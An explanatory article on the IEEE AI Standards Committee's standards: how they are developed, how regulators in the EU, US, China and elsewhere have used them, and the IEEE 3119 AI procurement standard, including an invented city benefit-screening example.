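# IEEE AI Standards Committee standards: use by regulators and public buyers, and criticisms

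## The committee, its standards and how a voluntary standard gains force

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a professional association of engineers based in the United States. Its Standards Association (IEEE SA) approves and publishes technical standards. These are documents in which specialists agree on terms, methods or requirements, so that products from different makers work together or two laboratories test the same thing in the same way. The best-known IEEE standards are probably the 802.11 family behind Wi-Fi, which IEEE's LAN/MAN Standards Committee develops.

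Volunteers in working groups, not IEEE SA staff, write these documents. Every working group answers to a sponsor committee, which is responsible for a standard from proposal through maintenance. One sponsor is the IEEE Computer Society Artificial Intelligence Standards Committee, here the AI Standards Committee (C/AISC in IEEE's codes). Its standards are voluntary. A regulator or public buyer can ignore them, study them, recommend them or make them compulsory, and any claim about the committee's influence depends on which of these has happened.

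### The committee and its list

The committee's founding rules, IEEE SA's *Policies and Procedures for Standards Development for the Artificial Intelligence Standards Committee* (2020), took effect in December 2020, but work began with an hour-long online meeting on 22 February 2021. The IEEE Computer Society (2021) invited anyone interested to attend. Ansgar Koene was the first chair. The rules make the committee responsible for "standards that enable the governance and practice of artificial intelligence" in machine learning, algorithms and the related use of data. This remit is very wide, and IEEE SA still uses the same wording.

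In October 2026 IEEE SA's list of the committee's published standards had 28 entries. It omitted IEEE 3482, on three-dimensional digital humans, which IEEE SA (2026) had also approved as a standard of this committee. The 28 fall roughly into four kinds.

Some are technical frameworks. The oldest, IEEE 3652.1, deals with federated learning, a way for several organisations to train one model while each keeps its own data. According to IEEE SA's *IEEE Guide for Architectural Framework and Application of Federated Machine Learning* (2021), it covers the categories of federated learning, the situations that suit each category, ways to evaluate performance, and regulatory requirements. The committee inherited this standard, which IEEE SA approved in September 2020, before the committee had started. Three later entries also concern federated learning, one on privacy and security, one on trustworthiness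 and one on versions that use a blockchain.

Other standards cover testing. IEEE 2841 recommends ways to evaluate and improve the reliability of deep learning algorithms, and IEEE 3198 provides a method for evaluating the fairness of machine learning, according to IEEE SA's *IEEE portfolio of AIS technology and impact standards and standards projects* ("AIS" stands for autonomous and intelligent systems). There are also robustness tests for image recognition and language processing.

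A third kind of standard sets requirements for a type of product. IEEE 2945, which IEEE SA (2023) published in March 2023, specifies an architecture for face recognition systems along with functional, performance and security requirements. The group also covers narrower products, such as language models for smart homes and software that generates digital clothes.

The governance standards come closest to public policy in their subject. IEEE 2863 is for the governing body of an organisation that develops or uses AI. IEEE SA's *IEEE Approved Draft Recommended Practice for Organizational Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes it as offering principles, processes for putting them into practice, and case studies that include conflicts between principles. IEEE 7015 is a framework for teaching data and AI skills. The Computer Society's Learning Technology Standards Committee jointly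 sponsors the project behind it, IEEE SA's *Standard for Data and Artificial Intelligence (AI) Literacy, Skills, and Readiness*, which was meant from the start to help governments design policies and measure their results.

About a dozen of the 28 concern fairness, robustness, privacy, explanation or oversight, the usual subjects of AI law. The rest are mostly engineering documents that a regulator would have little reason to cite, so their absence from official texts would not mean much.

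The age and type of the documents on the list also affect how much use governments could have made of them. Fifteen of the 28 are dated 2025 or 2026, and official guidance often takes longer to write than these documents have existed. IEEE distinguishes standards, which contain mandatory requirements ("shall"), from recommended practices ("should") and guides, which only suggest possible approaches ("may"). Going by the titles in IEEE SA's listings, 17 of the 28 are standards in this strict sense, six are recommended practices and five are guides. A buyer can ask a supplier to conform to the requirements for face recognition, but it is much less clear what conforming to the guide on federated learning would mean.

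### From proposal to publication

A standard begins as a Project Authorization Request, or PAR, a form that states the title, scope, purpose and need. The sponsor committee votes on it by simple majority. Under its rules, IEEE SA's AI Standards Committee should consider at this point the project's likely market acceptance (including technical feasibility), how it relates to existing standards, whether there are volunteers to lead it, and whether its scope is realistic. Usefulness to a regulator is not on this list, but a proposer can argue for it under "need". NesCom, a review committee of the IEEE SA Standards Board, then examines the form, and the Board approves or rejects the project.

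The working group now has four years. IEEE SA (2022) estimates that drafting takes from six months to more than three years. Some groups use the "individual method", in which each person votes, and others use the "entity method", in which companies and other organisations vote. Under both methods, anyone with a material interest may attend the meetings.

The sponsor committee decides whether to send a finished draft to a ballot. It can review only the procedure at this stage, so it cannot hold back a draft for being technically weak. The voters are people or organisations that have signed up for the ballot, and they need not have taken part in the drafting. A draft needs at least 75% approval, and even then the group must consider every negative vote that comes with a comment (IEEE, 2023). The ballot usually lasts six months to a year, sometimes longer.

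A second reviewing committee, RevCom, then checks whether the ballot shows consensus and whether everyone followed the rules, as IEEE SA's *Standards Board Operations Manual* sets out. If the Board agrees, IEEE SA publishes the standard, which becomes inactive after ten years unless a working group has revised it. People can appeal in writing within 30 days, but the committee hears appeals on procedure only, so they have to raise objections to the content in comments during drafting or the ballot.

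All of these checks concern agreement and fair process, not whether the method works. IEEE prints a notice in all its standards, including ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), that it "does not independently evaluate, test, or verify the accuracy" of what they contain. So if IEEE 3198 contains a fairness test, a large majority of the voters accepted it, but a regulator would still need to find out whether the test catches unfair systems.

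The time needed to develop a standard varies widely. The face recognition standard went from approved project to approved text in just over two years. IEEE 2863, on organisational governance, took from February 2020 to June 2026, well past the four-year limit, so the project must have had an extension. In the same period, the EU proposed, negotiated and adopted its AI Act. Lawmakers who wanted an IEEE text on AI governance then had only a draft to consult.

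### Standards that belong to other committees

The AI Standards Committee did not produce IEEE's best-known documents on AI ethics and AI purchasing, although people often associate them with it. The mistake is easy to make because IEEE SA's portfolio page lists AI standards from many committees together and mostly omits their sponsors. The numbering can also mislead, since IEEE 3119, on the procurement of AI and automated decision systems, falls among 3110, 3127, 3128 and 3129, which all do belong to the committee.

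The sponsor of IEEE 3119 is the Social Implications of Technology Standards Committee, which belongs to a separate IEEE society. IEEE SA approved the project in September 2021, and the finished 2025 standard appears among that committee's publications in IEEE SA's *PARs Under Development*. Four standards from the 7000 series are also missing from the AI Standards Committee's list:

- IEEE 7000, on ethical concerns in system design, comes from the Computer Society's Software & Systems Engineering Standards Committee, according to IEEE SA's *IEEE Standard Model Process for Addressing Ethical Concerns during System Design* (2021).
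- IEEE 7001, on the transparency of autonomous systems, comes from the Intelligent Transportation Systems committee of the Vehicular Technology Society. The Robotics and Automation Society's standards committee is joint sponsor in IEEE SA's *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (2022).
- IEEE 7003, on algorithmic bias, has the same sponsor as IEEE 7000, as IEEE SA's *IEEE Standard for Algorithmic Bias Considerations* (2025) shows.
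- IEEE 7010, on the effects of AI on human well-being, comes from the Standards Committee of the Systems, Man, and Cybernetics Society, the sponsor named in IEEE SA's *IEEE Recommended Practice for Assessing the Impact of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (2020).

IEEE 7015, on AI literacy, however, has a number from the same series and does belong to the AI Standards Committee. The P7999 drafts, on ethics oversight within organisations, involve both that committee and the Social Implications committee. For shared projects, IEEE SA's *Standards Board Operations Manual* requires the PAR to name one primary committee, whose procedures govern the project.

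If a ministry cites IEEE 7000 or a city buys software under IEEE 3119, that is evidence of IEEE's influence on AI policy, but not evidence that anyone has used the AI Standards Committee's standards.

### How a voluntary standard comes to bind

IEEE's standard notice describes use of its standards as "wholly voluntary" and warns that complying with one does not amount to complying with any regulation. It also mentions that laws and regulations use IEEE standards by reference. Publishing a standard does not create a duty to follow it. Someone else has to create that duty, and there are four common ways to do so.

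A voluntary standard can gain force when a law refers to it. The US Energy Policy Act of 2005 required state regulators to consider connection rules based on IEEE 1547, a standard from IEEE's Standards Coordinating Committee 21 for connecting small generators to the electricity grid. Where a state adopted such rules, generators had to meet the standard to get connected.

A regulator can recognise a standard without requiring it. The US Food and Drug Administration keeps a list of recognised standards for medical devices, and a manufacturer can declare conformity with one of them to help show that a device meets the agency's requirements. The manufacturer can submit other evidence instead, but using a recognised standard is often easier.

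A buyer can write the standard into a contract. This needs no legislation, which makes it attractive to a city or agency that wants to move quickly. The duty binds only the parties to that contract, and its strength depends on the drafting. A clause requiring a supplier to "follow" a document full of "should" statements gives the buyer little to enforce.

Finally, another standards body can adopt the text. IEEE 7000 became an international standard in November 2022, when a joint committee of ISO and IEC, the two large international standards organisations, adopted it through a fast-track procedure. Denmark's standards body then adopted the ISO/IEC/IEEE version unchanged as a Danish standard. Such adoption widens a standard's audience and may make a government more comfortable with it, but the Danish version is still voluntary. A body can also refer to another's text without adopting it. Experts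 at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, justify such references on a form. In the form for IEEE 3652.1, the ITU's stated reason is that the guide helps in considering how federated learning works and what managing it requires.

The EU has a special form of recognition for standards, which the AI Act uses for high-risk AI systems. A *harmonised standard* is a European standard written at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. Once the Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal, products that follow it receive a *presumption of conformity*, meaning that authorities presume they meet the legal requirements the standard covers. A company may use another method, but it must then show that the result satisfies the law. Authorities can still act if they have evidence that a product falls short, even if it follows the standard.

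Only CEN, CENELEC and ETSI can write harmonised standards, so an IEEE standard cannot itself bring a presumption of conformity. Its content would first have to be incorporated into a European standard. For the AI Act, JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, is responsible for most of that work.

### Five degrees of uptake

"Governments use this standard" can mean anything from a link on a website to a legal duty. Five degrees cover most of the range, from weakest to strongest:

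1. **Listed in a catalogue.** IEEE 3652.1 has an entry in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. The entry reproduces IEEE's own description and reports no use cases, and the OECD adds that neither it nor its member countries vet or endorse the tools in the catalogue.
2. **Analysed by an official body.** The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, has compared IEEE standards with the requirements of the AI Act.
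3. **Cited in guidance.** An example would be a data protection authority that tells developers, in non-binding advice, that a particular fairness test is one reasonable way to check a system.
4. **Required by a contract or rule.** A city's tender might oblige suppliers of face recognition to meet IEEE 2945. The state rules based on IEEE 1547 also belong here.
5. **Given legal effect.** Following the standard changes a company's position under the law. A toy maker that follows the relevant harmonised parts of EN 71, the European standard for toy safety, benefits from a presumption that its toys meet the requirements of EU law which those parts cover.

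A standard need not pass through these degrees in order, and a high number of listings is weak evidence that standards have reached the later ones. In July 2025 IEEE SA announced that a new International AI Standards Exchange included more than 100 of its AI-related standards, but inclusion is only the first degree. Adoption by another standards body, such as ISO or a national standards institute, is not a separate degree because these bodies are usually not regulators or buyers. It counts only once a public authority uses the adopted text.

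## Use by regulators in the European Union, the United States, China and elsewhere

In the EU, only one AI Standards Committee document has clearly reached the second degree of uptake, analysis by an official body. It is a draft of IEEE 2841, on evaluating deep learning, which the JRC analysed in a 2023 study while the AI Act was still a proposal.

### The Joint Research Centre's review

Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues (2023), in *AI Watch*, compared eight IEEE documents with the draft AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems. Five were standards or draft standards, and three were sets of criteria from an IEEE ethics certification programme. IEEE SA supplied the texts, many of them unpublished drafts. The researchers wrote mainly for the European standards bodies, which were about to plan their own work on AI.

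Two JRC experts read each document independently, answered the same questionnaire and then met to agree on a joint assessment. They scored each legal requirement from 0 to 1, a figure that approximates breadth of coverage multiplied by depth. A text that touched on every paragraph of an article, but only in half the depth a company would need, would score about 0.5. Other experts then compared the most relevant documents with the work of ISO and IEC. The JRC report advises readers not to rely on the scores alone, which seems right, since they came from a discussion between two people.

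These are the scores for the five standards. A dash means that the reviewers gave no score because the text barely covered the requirement.

| Requirement in the draft AI Act | P2841 (deep learning) | P7003 (bias) | P7001 (transparency) | 7000 (ethical design) | 7010 (well-being) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 0.20 | 0.56 | – | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Data and data governance | – | 0.60 | – | 0.25 | – |
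| Record keeping | – | – | 0.75 | – | – |
| Transparency to users | – | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.33 | – |
| Human oversight | – | 0.19 | 0.38 | – | – |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | 0.50 | 0.12 | – | – | – |
| Quality management | 0.17 | – | – | – | 0.12 |

Of these five, only P2841 belongs to the AI Standards Committee. It scored 0.50 for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, the highest of the eight documents, but the three standards the reviewers singled out as highly valuable were P7003, P7001 and IEEE 7000.

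One reason was that the draft contained little technical detail. It listed many things for developers to check, including their code, training data, hardware and resistance to adversarial examples (inputs designed to fool a model), but gave much less detail on how to run these checks or which measures to use. Two companies could therefore follow it and test their systems to quite different standards. It also focused on supervised classification, where a model learns to sort inputs into labelled categories, and covered the assessment of a single model, although most high-risk products contain several software components.

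The other reason was overlap with existing ISO and IEC documents on the robustness of neural networks, measuring classification performance and testing AI software. Some of these gave more help in choosing measures, and a European drafter who wanted a text on robustness could better start from the ISO and IEC documents. The reviewers still saw some use in P2841's table for choosing checks according to the severity of a hazard and the stage of development.

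The January 2022 draft of P7003, by contrast, had unfinished sections, and the reviewers wanted more guidance on choosing fairness measures. However, it covered bias, on which ISO and IEC had little to offer. Their technical report on the subject contained no requirements, and their planned specification was "little more than an outline". The reviewers recommended that European standardisers find a way to use the IEEE work, apparently giving the gap in existing standards at least as much weight as the quality of the draft.

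This is weak evidence about the committee as a whole. The reviewers read a June 2021 draft of IEEE 2841, and the published version may be better. They did not assess the committee's work on federated learning or organisational governance, though they mentioned IEEE documents on both subjects as candidates for a later review. The study is a technical report by Commission scientists and states that it does not necessarily reflect the Commission's position, so its praise for P7003 is not official guidance telling companies to use the standard.

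### Why praise does not bring a presumption of conformity

The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, not IEEE, to write standards for the AI Act. A company that fully followed IEEE P7003 would therefore have useful evidence to show an authority, but would not be presumed to comply with the Act.

CEN and CENELEC can refer to international standards or adopt them whole under the Vienna Agreement, which links CEN with ISO, and the Frankfurt Agreement, which links CENELEC with IEC. The European Commission's *Verständnis der Standardisierung des KI-Gesetzes*, a set of questions and answers on the AI Act's standards, names ISO, IEC and ITU as international bodies to which European experts contribute, but does not mention IEEE.

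No rule forbids using an IEEE text. According to iTeh's *CEN/CLC/JTC 21*, the committee's scope includes considering standards from "other relevant organisations", and gives ISO and IEC's joint AI work as an example. Soler Garrido and colleagues thought arrangements like those with ISO and IEC were also possible with IEEE, and pointed to a renewed liaison between IEEE and the ISO/IEC committee on AI. IEEE's disadvantage is therefore partly practical, because its texts need a special arrangement instead of the routine one that covers ISO and IEC texts.

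The content of the standards is also a problem, including for ISO and IEC. According to the Commission, the aims and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation, do not match the quality management system that the AI Act requires. The Commission therefore requested a new European standard. According to a newsletter from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2024), JTC 21 also declined in 2024 to develop two key standards jointly with ISO/IEC.

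The Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief written shortly after the Act's adoption, gives the main reason for the mismatch. International AI standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation that uses AI, whereas the Act protects the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals. For example, a bank may regard a biased credit model mainly as a threat to its reputation, and manage that threat well without helping people wrongly refused credit. The objection to ISO/IEC 42001 might well apply to IEEE 2863, the AI Standards Committee's text on organisational governance, since it too is for organisations and their governing bodies.

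The brief also states that documents containing only guidance and recommendations cannot support a presumption of conformity. This rules out 11 of the committee's 28 published documents in their present form, including IEEE 2841, because they are recommended practices or guides. European drafters could change "should" to "shall" in IEEE 2841, but they would also have to add clear criteria for choosing accuracy measures and thresholds. The brief calls for such criteria in accuracy standards, and the JRC's reviewers found P2841 weak on this point.

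### The indirect route of IEEE 7000

IEEE 7000 has come closest to getting around these obstacles. It describes how a design team can identify the values a product affects, turn them into requirements and trace those requirements into the finished system. The JRC's reviewers liked this focus on products, which ISO and IEC's guidance on AI risk lacked. They also noted that ISO and IEC were planning to adopt the standard, which would make later European adoption easier.

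IEEE 7000 is now also ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000, but it would need to go through several more steps before it could have legal effect under the AI Act. CEN and CENELEC would have to adopt it as a European standard, probably with changes. The Commission would then check it against the Act, and an annex would have to show which clause covers which legal requirement. The Commission could cite it in the Official Journal only after these steps. Denmark's adoption of the text does not count towards this because it produced only a national standard.

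The changes would be substantial because IEEE 7000 deals mainly with the early stages of design, while the Act requires providers to manage risks for as long as a system is in use. The standard also leaves the choice of values largely to the design team, so a company could apply the process correctly and still give too little weight to discrimination or safety.

It is hard to establish whether JTC 21 has used any IEEE text since 2023. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* says the committee adopts standards from organisations such as ISO/IEC JTC 1, the joint committee of ISO and IEC for information technology. Neither JTC 21's stated scope nor the Commission's questions and answers mentions an IEEE document. But these general descriptions would not show a borrowed definition or a bibliography entry in one of the 24 standards that JTC 21 had published by iTeh's count. Outsiders also see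 little of the drafting, a complaint that led to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). IEEE's ideas may therefore have had more influence than references to its standards suggest.

### The AI Act's standards in December 2026

JTC 21's own work has been slow, as European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated by Tristan Marcelin in October 2026) describes. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. In October 2025 they agreed on exceptional measures, described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). These allow them to publish a draft without a separate formal vote if it passes its public enquiry.

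Soler Garrido and colleagues had argued that adopting existing international work would greatly reduce the time needed. The delays do not prove them right, because heavily adapting a text can take as long as writing a new one. The Joint Research Centre's *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan* found that the international standards then under consideration only partly covered the Act's requirements, so much of the drafting would have remained.

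The first result was EN 18286, on quality management systems for providers of AI systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July. The Commission cited it in the Official Journal through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, and it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to the Digital Policy Alert database. This is the fifth degree of uptake, which no other standard had reached under the AI Act as of October. IEEE probably lost little as a result, since none of the eight documents in the JRC's study scored above 0.38 on quality management.

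The other standards were still in development in October. They include prEN 18282, on cybersecurity, which iTeh's *prEN 18282* (2026) shows as a draft in July. JTC 21 also has a draft standard on bias, prEN 18283. In 2023, the main attraction of P7003, now published as IEEE 7003, was that nobody else had a comparable text. Once a European standard on bias is ready and cited, EU providers will have much less reason to choose the IEEE one.

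Partly because the standards were missing, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI, of 8 July 2026 postpones the duties for high-risk systems. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI within products covered by other EU safety laws. This gives JTC 21 more time, and in principle also gives more time to anyone who wants it to consider an IEEE text. Because the drafts are already well advanced, comments on individual clauses are more likely to succeed than a proposal to adopt a whole document.

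The Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, by October 2026. It points companies to a code of practice, which brings no presumption of conformity. A future request would still go to the European standards bodies, but IEEE could contribute on a new subject.

If the standards bodies do not deliver the standards, the AI Act lets the Commission issue "common specifications", which also bring a presumption of conformity. The Commission could draw on IEEE's work in writing them. In 2026 the EU postponed the duties instead of issuing common specifications.

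The EU's 2012 standardisation regulation gives CEN, CENELEC and ETSI their privileged position. It also lets the Commission identify specifications from other bodies for use in public purchasing of information technology, so EU law does not exclude IEEE entirely. A proposed new standardisation regulation would improve IEEE's standing under the AI Act only if it enlarged the list of European bodies or allowed the Commission to cite outside specifications in support of product laws; faster procedures within CEN and CENELEC would not change that standing.

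### The United States

Regulators face a much lower formal obstacle to using IEEE standards in the US than in the EU. Since 1996, federal law has required agencies to use voluntary consensus standards where practical, and it does not restrict them to standards from a short list of bodies. An agency could therefore adopt an IEEE standard directly. However, the US has no general federal AI law comparable to the EU's, so there are few legal requirements for such a standard to support.

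The central federal document is the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is voluntary for companies. It takes much of its vocabulary from ISO, IEC and the OECD. NIST also publishes "crosswalks", tables that match parts of the framework to parts of other documents, including ISO/IEC 42001 and Singapore's AI Verify. A crosswalk helps a company that already uses one document see how much of the other it has covered. This counts as analysis, the second degree of use, and does not mean that NIST recommends the other document. NIST's 2019 plan for federal work on AI standards lists projects from IEEE's 7000 series. This is the first degree of use, and the projects are mostly the work of committees other than the AI Standards Committee.

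The Food and Drug Administration goes further with some IEEE standards by recognising them, which gives them legal effect, the fifth degree. Its list of recognised standards for medical devices includes parts of the 11073 family, on communication between devices, from IEEE's Engineering in Medicine and Biology Society. A new entry on medical AI would not necessarily be the AI Standards Committee's work, because IEEE 2801, on the quality of medical datasets, and IEEE 2802, on terms for evaluating AI medical devices, also come from the Engineering in Medicine and Biology Society.

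State laws leave more room for IEEE standards. Colorado's AI law, as first passed in 2024, referred companies to NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001, or to another recognised framework of equivalent substance. A Texas law of 2025 gives a defence to some companies that discover their own violations, provided they substantially comply with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised risk management framework. California's 2025 law on frontier models requires large developers to explain how they take national and international standards into account, but doesn't prescribe particular standards.

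None of these three laws names an IEEE standard, but a company could try to rely on one. IEEE 2863 would be a natural candidate in Texas, but the company would have to show that a governance text approved only in June 2026 counts as a "recognized" framework for managing risk. It would be safer to use the NIST document, which the law names. A law that names one framework steers most companies towards it, even if the law allows others. Agency guidance and the laws of other states may treat IEEE differently.

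### China

China has its own large system of national standards, in which those prefixed GB are mandatory and those prefixed GB/T are recommended. In 2024 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and three other bodies issued guidelines for AI standards, with targets of more than 50 new national and industry standards by 2026 and Chinese participation in writing more than 20 international ones. The government therefore relies mainly on domestic standards, which it can make binding without IEEE's involvement.

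Some Chinese national standards cover the same subjects as the AI Standards Committee's, but similar titles are poor evidence of adoption. GB/T 41772, from 2022, sets technical requirements for face recognition systems, as does the committee's IEEE 2945. The Chinese standard cannot have adopted the finished IEEE text, which IEEE SA published later, in March 2023. Chinese companies also help to draft some of the committee's standards, so ideas could just as easily have moved from China to IEEE.

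Formal adoption is easier to recognise. When a Chinese national standard adopts an ISO or IEC text, its cover gives the original's number and states whether the Chinese version is identical or modified. A similar note citing an IEEE standard would be good evidence that China had adopted the text, and a ministry rule requiring that standard would reach the fourth degree. Overlap without such a note does not meet the first degree.

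### The United Kingdom, Singapore and Canada

In the UK, IEEE standards appear in the database of the AI Standards Hub, which the Alan Turing Institute runs with the national standards and measurement bodies.

Singapore's government built its own testing framework, AI Verify, and has worked to align it with NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001. Canada's federal government requires its departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire it wrote itself, before they use automated systems for many administrative decisions. Both tools serve a purpose that IEEE's governance standards also address. A department or company could still use an IEEE standard to inform its answers, but any obligation comes from the government's own document.

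## Public procurement and IEEE 3119

IEEE 3119, which the Social Implications of Technology Standards Committee sponsors, gives public buyers a process for purchasing AI and setting conditions for suppliers. Its requirements apply to the buyer's conduct, not to the AI product, which affects where evidence of the standard's use might appear.

### Why buyers wanted a standard

Governments buy much of their AI from private companies. In *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities, five of which could not develop AI themselves. The cities mostly checked AI as they would any other software, for security, ease of use and compatibility with existing systems. They did not usually ask whether a tool worked for its purpose, or how it would perform on people unlike those in its training data. One team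 bought a chatbot without discussing the risk of wrong answers with the vendor.

These checks miss a lot because developers build AI differently from ordinary software. *Procuring Public-Sector AI* (Eslami, Heidari and colleagues, 2025), a guide for local governments, explains that programmers write the rules of ordinary software by hand and can, at least in theory, make it accurate by design. A machine learning system derives its rules from data, and even its developers may not understand them. A buyer therefore needs evidence about data and performance that it would not need for a payroll program.

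Such evidence is hard to compare. Sanchez-Graells, in *Procuring AI without understanding it. Way to go?*, quotes a report in which vendors complained that competitors won contracts by citing whichever performance measure made their product look best. The Open Contracting Partnership (2024) said buyers had no settled standards, certification or audits for AI to rely on. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found cases in which industry introduced AI capabilities to federal agencies that had set no specific AI requirements.

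Gisele Waters, who chaired the IEEE working group, encountered the problem in healthcare. In *AI for Government*, a podcast from NASPO, the US association of state procurement officials, she describes a clinic for older patients that had to combine complex blood data from its own and vendors' applications. She says the legal and technical experts did not realize how much AI changed the diagnostic and privacy requirements, and that there was no standard to consult.

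### From project to publication

IEEE SA approved the IEEE 3119 project on 23 September 2021, and the working group first met four weeks later. By then 48 people from 12 countries had expressed interest, most of them from North America, according to IEEE SA's *Process Model and Requirements Aimed at AI Procurement*. The group's first tasks were to review existing definitions of AI in procurement, collect past cases and agree on a type of process model.

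The original project also covered AI that governments develop themselves or jointly with companies. The published standard covers only commercial products and services bought under a formal contract or contract framework, according to IEEE (2025). StandICT.eu's catalogue entry, *Standard for the Procurement of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision Systems*, gives the draft's wider scope, so readers who rely on it could miss the change.

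The working group also wanted to test the draft with public agencies in regulatory sandboxes, where an agency can try out a new procedure on real cases under relaxed legal constraints. The available account is Sumability's *New IEEE Standard Aims to Strengthen AI Procurement with Sandbox Testing Approach*, an automated summary of an article by the people behind the draft. The group approached 12 agencies, and two looked promising: an EU agency and a consortium of UK local governments. Both would have faced lengthy approvals, as well as technical and political difficulties.

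The summary does not give a final outcome, and four searches did not find the original article. IEEE SA's pages promoting the finished standard do not mention a test with either body. A test may have happened without publicity, but there is no public evidence of how long the process takes an agency or whether it leads to better purchases. Such trials are possible, as teams from bodies including the Food Standards Agency took part in a UK pilot of the World Economic Forum's earlier guidelines for buying AI, and the Forum published an analysis of it.

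IEEE published the standard on 23 May 2025, three years and eight months after approving the project. It is 177 pages long and, according to Waters, includes more than 26 tools, such as templates and scoring guides.

### The six processes

The 2021 plan had five stages, including a single stage for evaluating technology. The finished standard has separate processes for evaluating the vendor, evaluating the product, and monitoring. The draft that the group wanted to test in sandboxes had no separate process for preparing the solicitation, the documents that invite suppliers to bid. IEEE SA's *Why Guidelines and Regulatory Compliance are Needed in AI Procurement* presents the later addition of this process as significant because buyers can use it to set AI-specific requirements before bids arrive.

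IEEE's public descriptions name the processes and some of the tools but do not list every document a buyer must produce. The table therefore fills gaps with what each stage of public purchasing usually produces.

| Process | What the buyer does | Typical document | Main AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem definition | Brings together purchasing, technical, legal and service staff, describes the need and checks whether AI suits it | Statement of need, first risk register | Buying AI that cannot solve the problem |
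| Solicitation preparation | Turns the need into questions and requirements, including on data and the supplier's governance | Request for proposals | Suppliers leaving out training data or known limits |
| Vendor evaluation | Scores each supplier's ability to manage AI responsibly | Completed scoring rubric | A supplier that cannot detect or correct failures |
| Solution evaluation | Examines the product in its intended use | Evaluation report, updated risk register | Errors and bias under local conditions |
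| Contract negotiation | Turns remaining risks into duties for the supplier | Signed contract | Secrecy, lock-in and no remedy for harm |
| Contract monitoring | Checks results, incidents and changes to the product | Monitoring reports | Declining performance or unplanned uses |

A risk register lists possible harms and usually records how likely and serious each one is, who is responsible for it and what they will do about it. The buyer updates it as the purchase proceeds, so that a concern raised in the first meeting can lead to a question for bidders, then a test and finally a contract clause.

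In this invented example, a city receives 20,000 applications for housing benefit a year and wants software that flags people who may be ineligible. While defining the problem, staff find that most delays come from missing documents, which a simple reminder system could fix without AI. They still want help finding the 1,000 applicants (5%) who are ineligible. They decide that the software may select applications for checking but may never refuse one.

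In the solicitation, the city asks bidders where their training data came from and requires separate error rates for eligible and ineligible people. One bidder gives an impressive demonstration but loses points in the vendor evaluation because it has no procedure for reporting incidents.

The leading bidder advertises 90% accuracy, and the city confirms this figure by testing the product on old applications whose correct outcome it knows. The tool flags 90% of ineligible applicants and 10% of eligible ones. In a normal year, it would flag 900 applicants correctly and 1,900 wrongly, so about two thirds of those flagged would be entitled to their benefit. The city might still buy the tool, since a flag only leads to a check, but it now knows that it would need staff for 2,800 checks a year.

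The contract caps wrong flags at 10% of eligible applicants, both overall and within each large language group. It also gives the city access for audits and requires notice of updates. Six months later, monitoring shows that an update has raised the rate to 15%, which would mean 2,850 wrongly flagged people a year. The city can require a correction because the rate exceeds the cap. Without the cap, it could have detected the problem but would have had no right to a remedy.

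Monitoring also has to cover unplanned uses. In the NASPO podcast, Cari Miller, another leader of the standard's development, describes how a US local government used cameras or similar sensors on rubbish trucks to find potholes. The devices also began to record homeless encampments. Testing their pothole detection before purchase would probably not have revealed this use.

### Evidence of use since publication

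The only specific evidence of a public buyer considering IEEE 3119 comes from Australia. In a testimonial in IEEE SA's *IEEE Responsible Procurement of AI Training*, Werner van Huffel of the Queensland Ambulance Service writes that two colleagues took the course, briefed the executive committee and recommended IEEE 3119 as a foundational standard for the service's AI and procurement practices. The recommendation does not show that the service adopted the standard, and the testimonial appears on a page that sells the course.

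Queensland's AI policy requires state agencies to base their AI governance on ISO 38507, according to Crown Law's *Release of Queensland Government Artificial Intelligence Policy*. This requirement is the fourth degree of uptake. The Queensland Government also directs staff to ISO 42001 and ISO 22989 for further advice. If the ambulance service adopted IEEE 3119, it would probably use it alongside ISO 38507.

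Most other mentions are publicity or catalogue entries. StandICT.eu and AI Standards Hub's *Standard for the Procurement of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision Systems* list the project, which is the first degree of uptake. The standard's leaders found a good audience of state purchasing officials on the NASPO podcast, but their interview is not NASPO guidance. Waters advised listeners to start their AI policies from existing examples, including those of the GovAI Coalition, a network of US state and local governments.

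IEEE SA also states that the standard "aligns" with the EU AI Act, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO 42001. This may help a buyer who already works with those documents, but the claim is the publisher's own assessment and creates no presumption of conformity.

Four web searches, for tenders, requests for proposals, state policies and Queensland documents, found no buyer's document that cites IEEE 3119. They could easily have missed one, because many tender documents are in purchasing portals that search engines cover poorly, and a citation may appear only in an annex. A buyer that follows the standard also has little reason to mention it to suppliers, since its requirements apply to the buyer. It is more likely to be cited in an internal purchasing manual than in a tender, and governments do not always publish these manuals.

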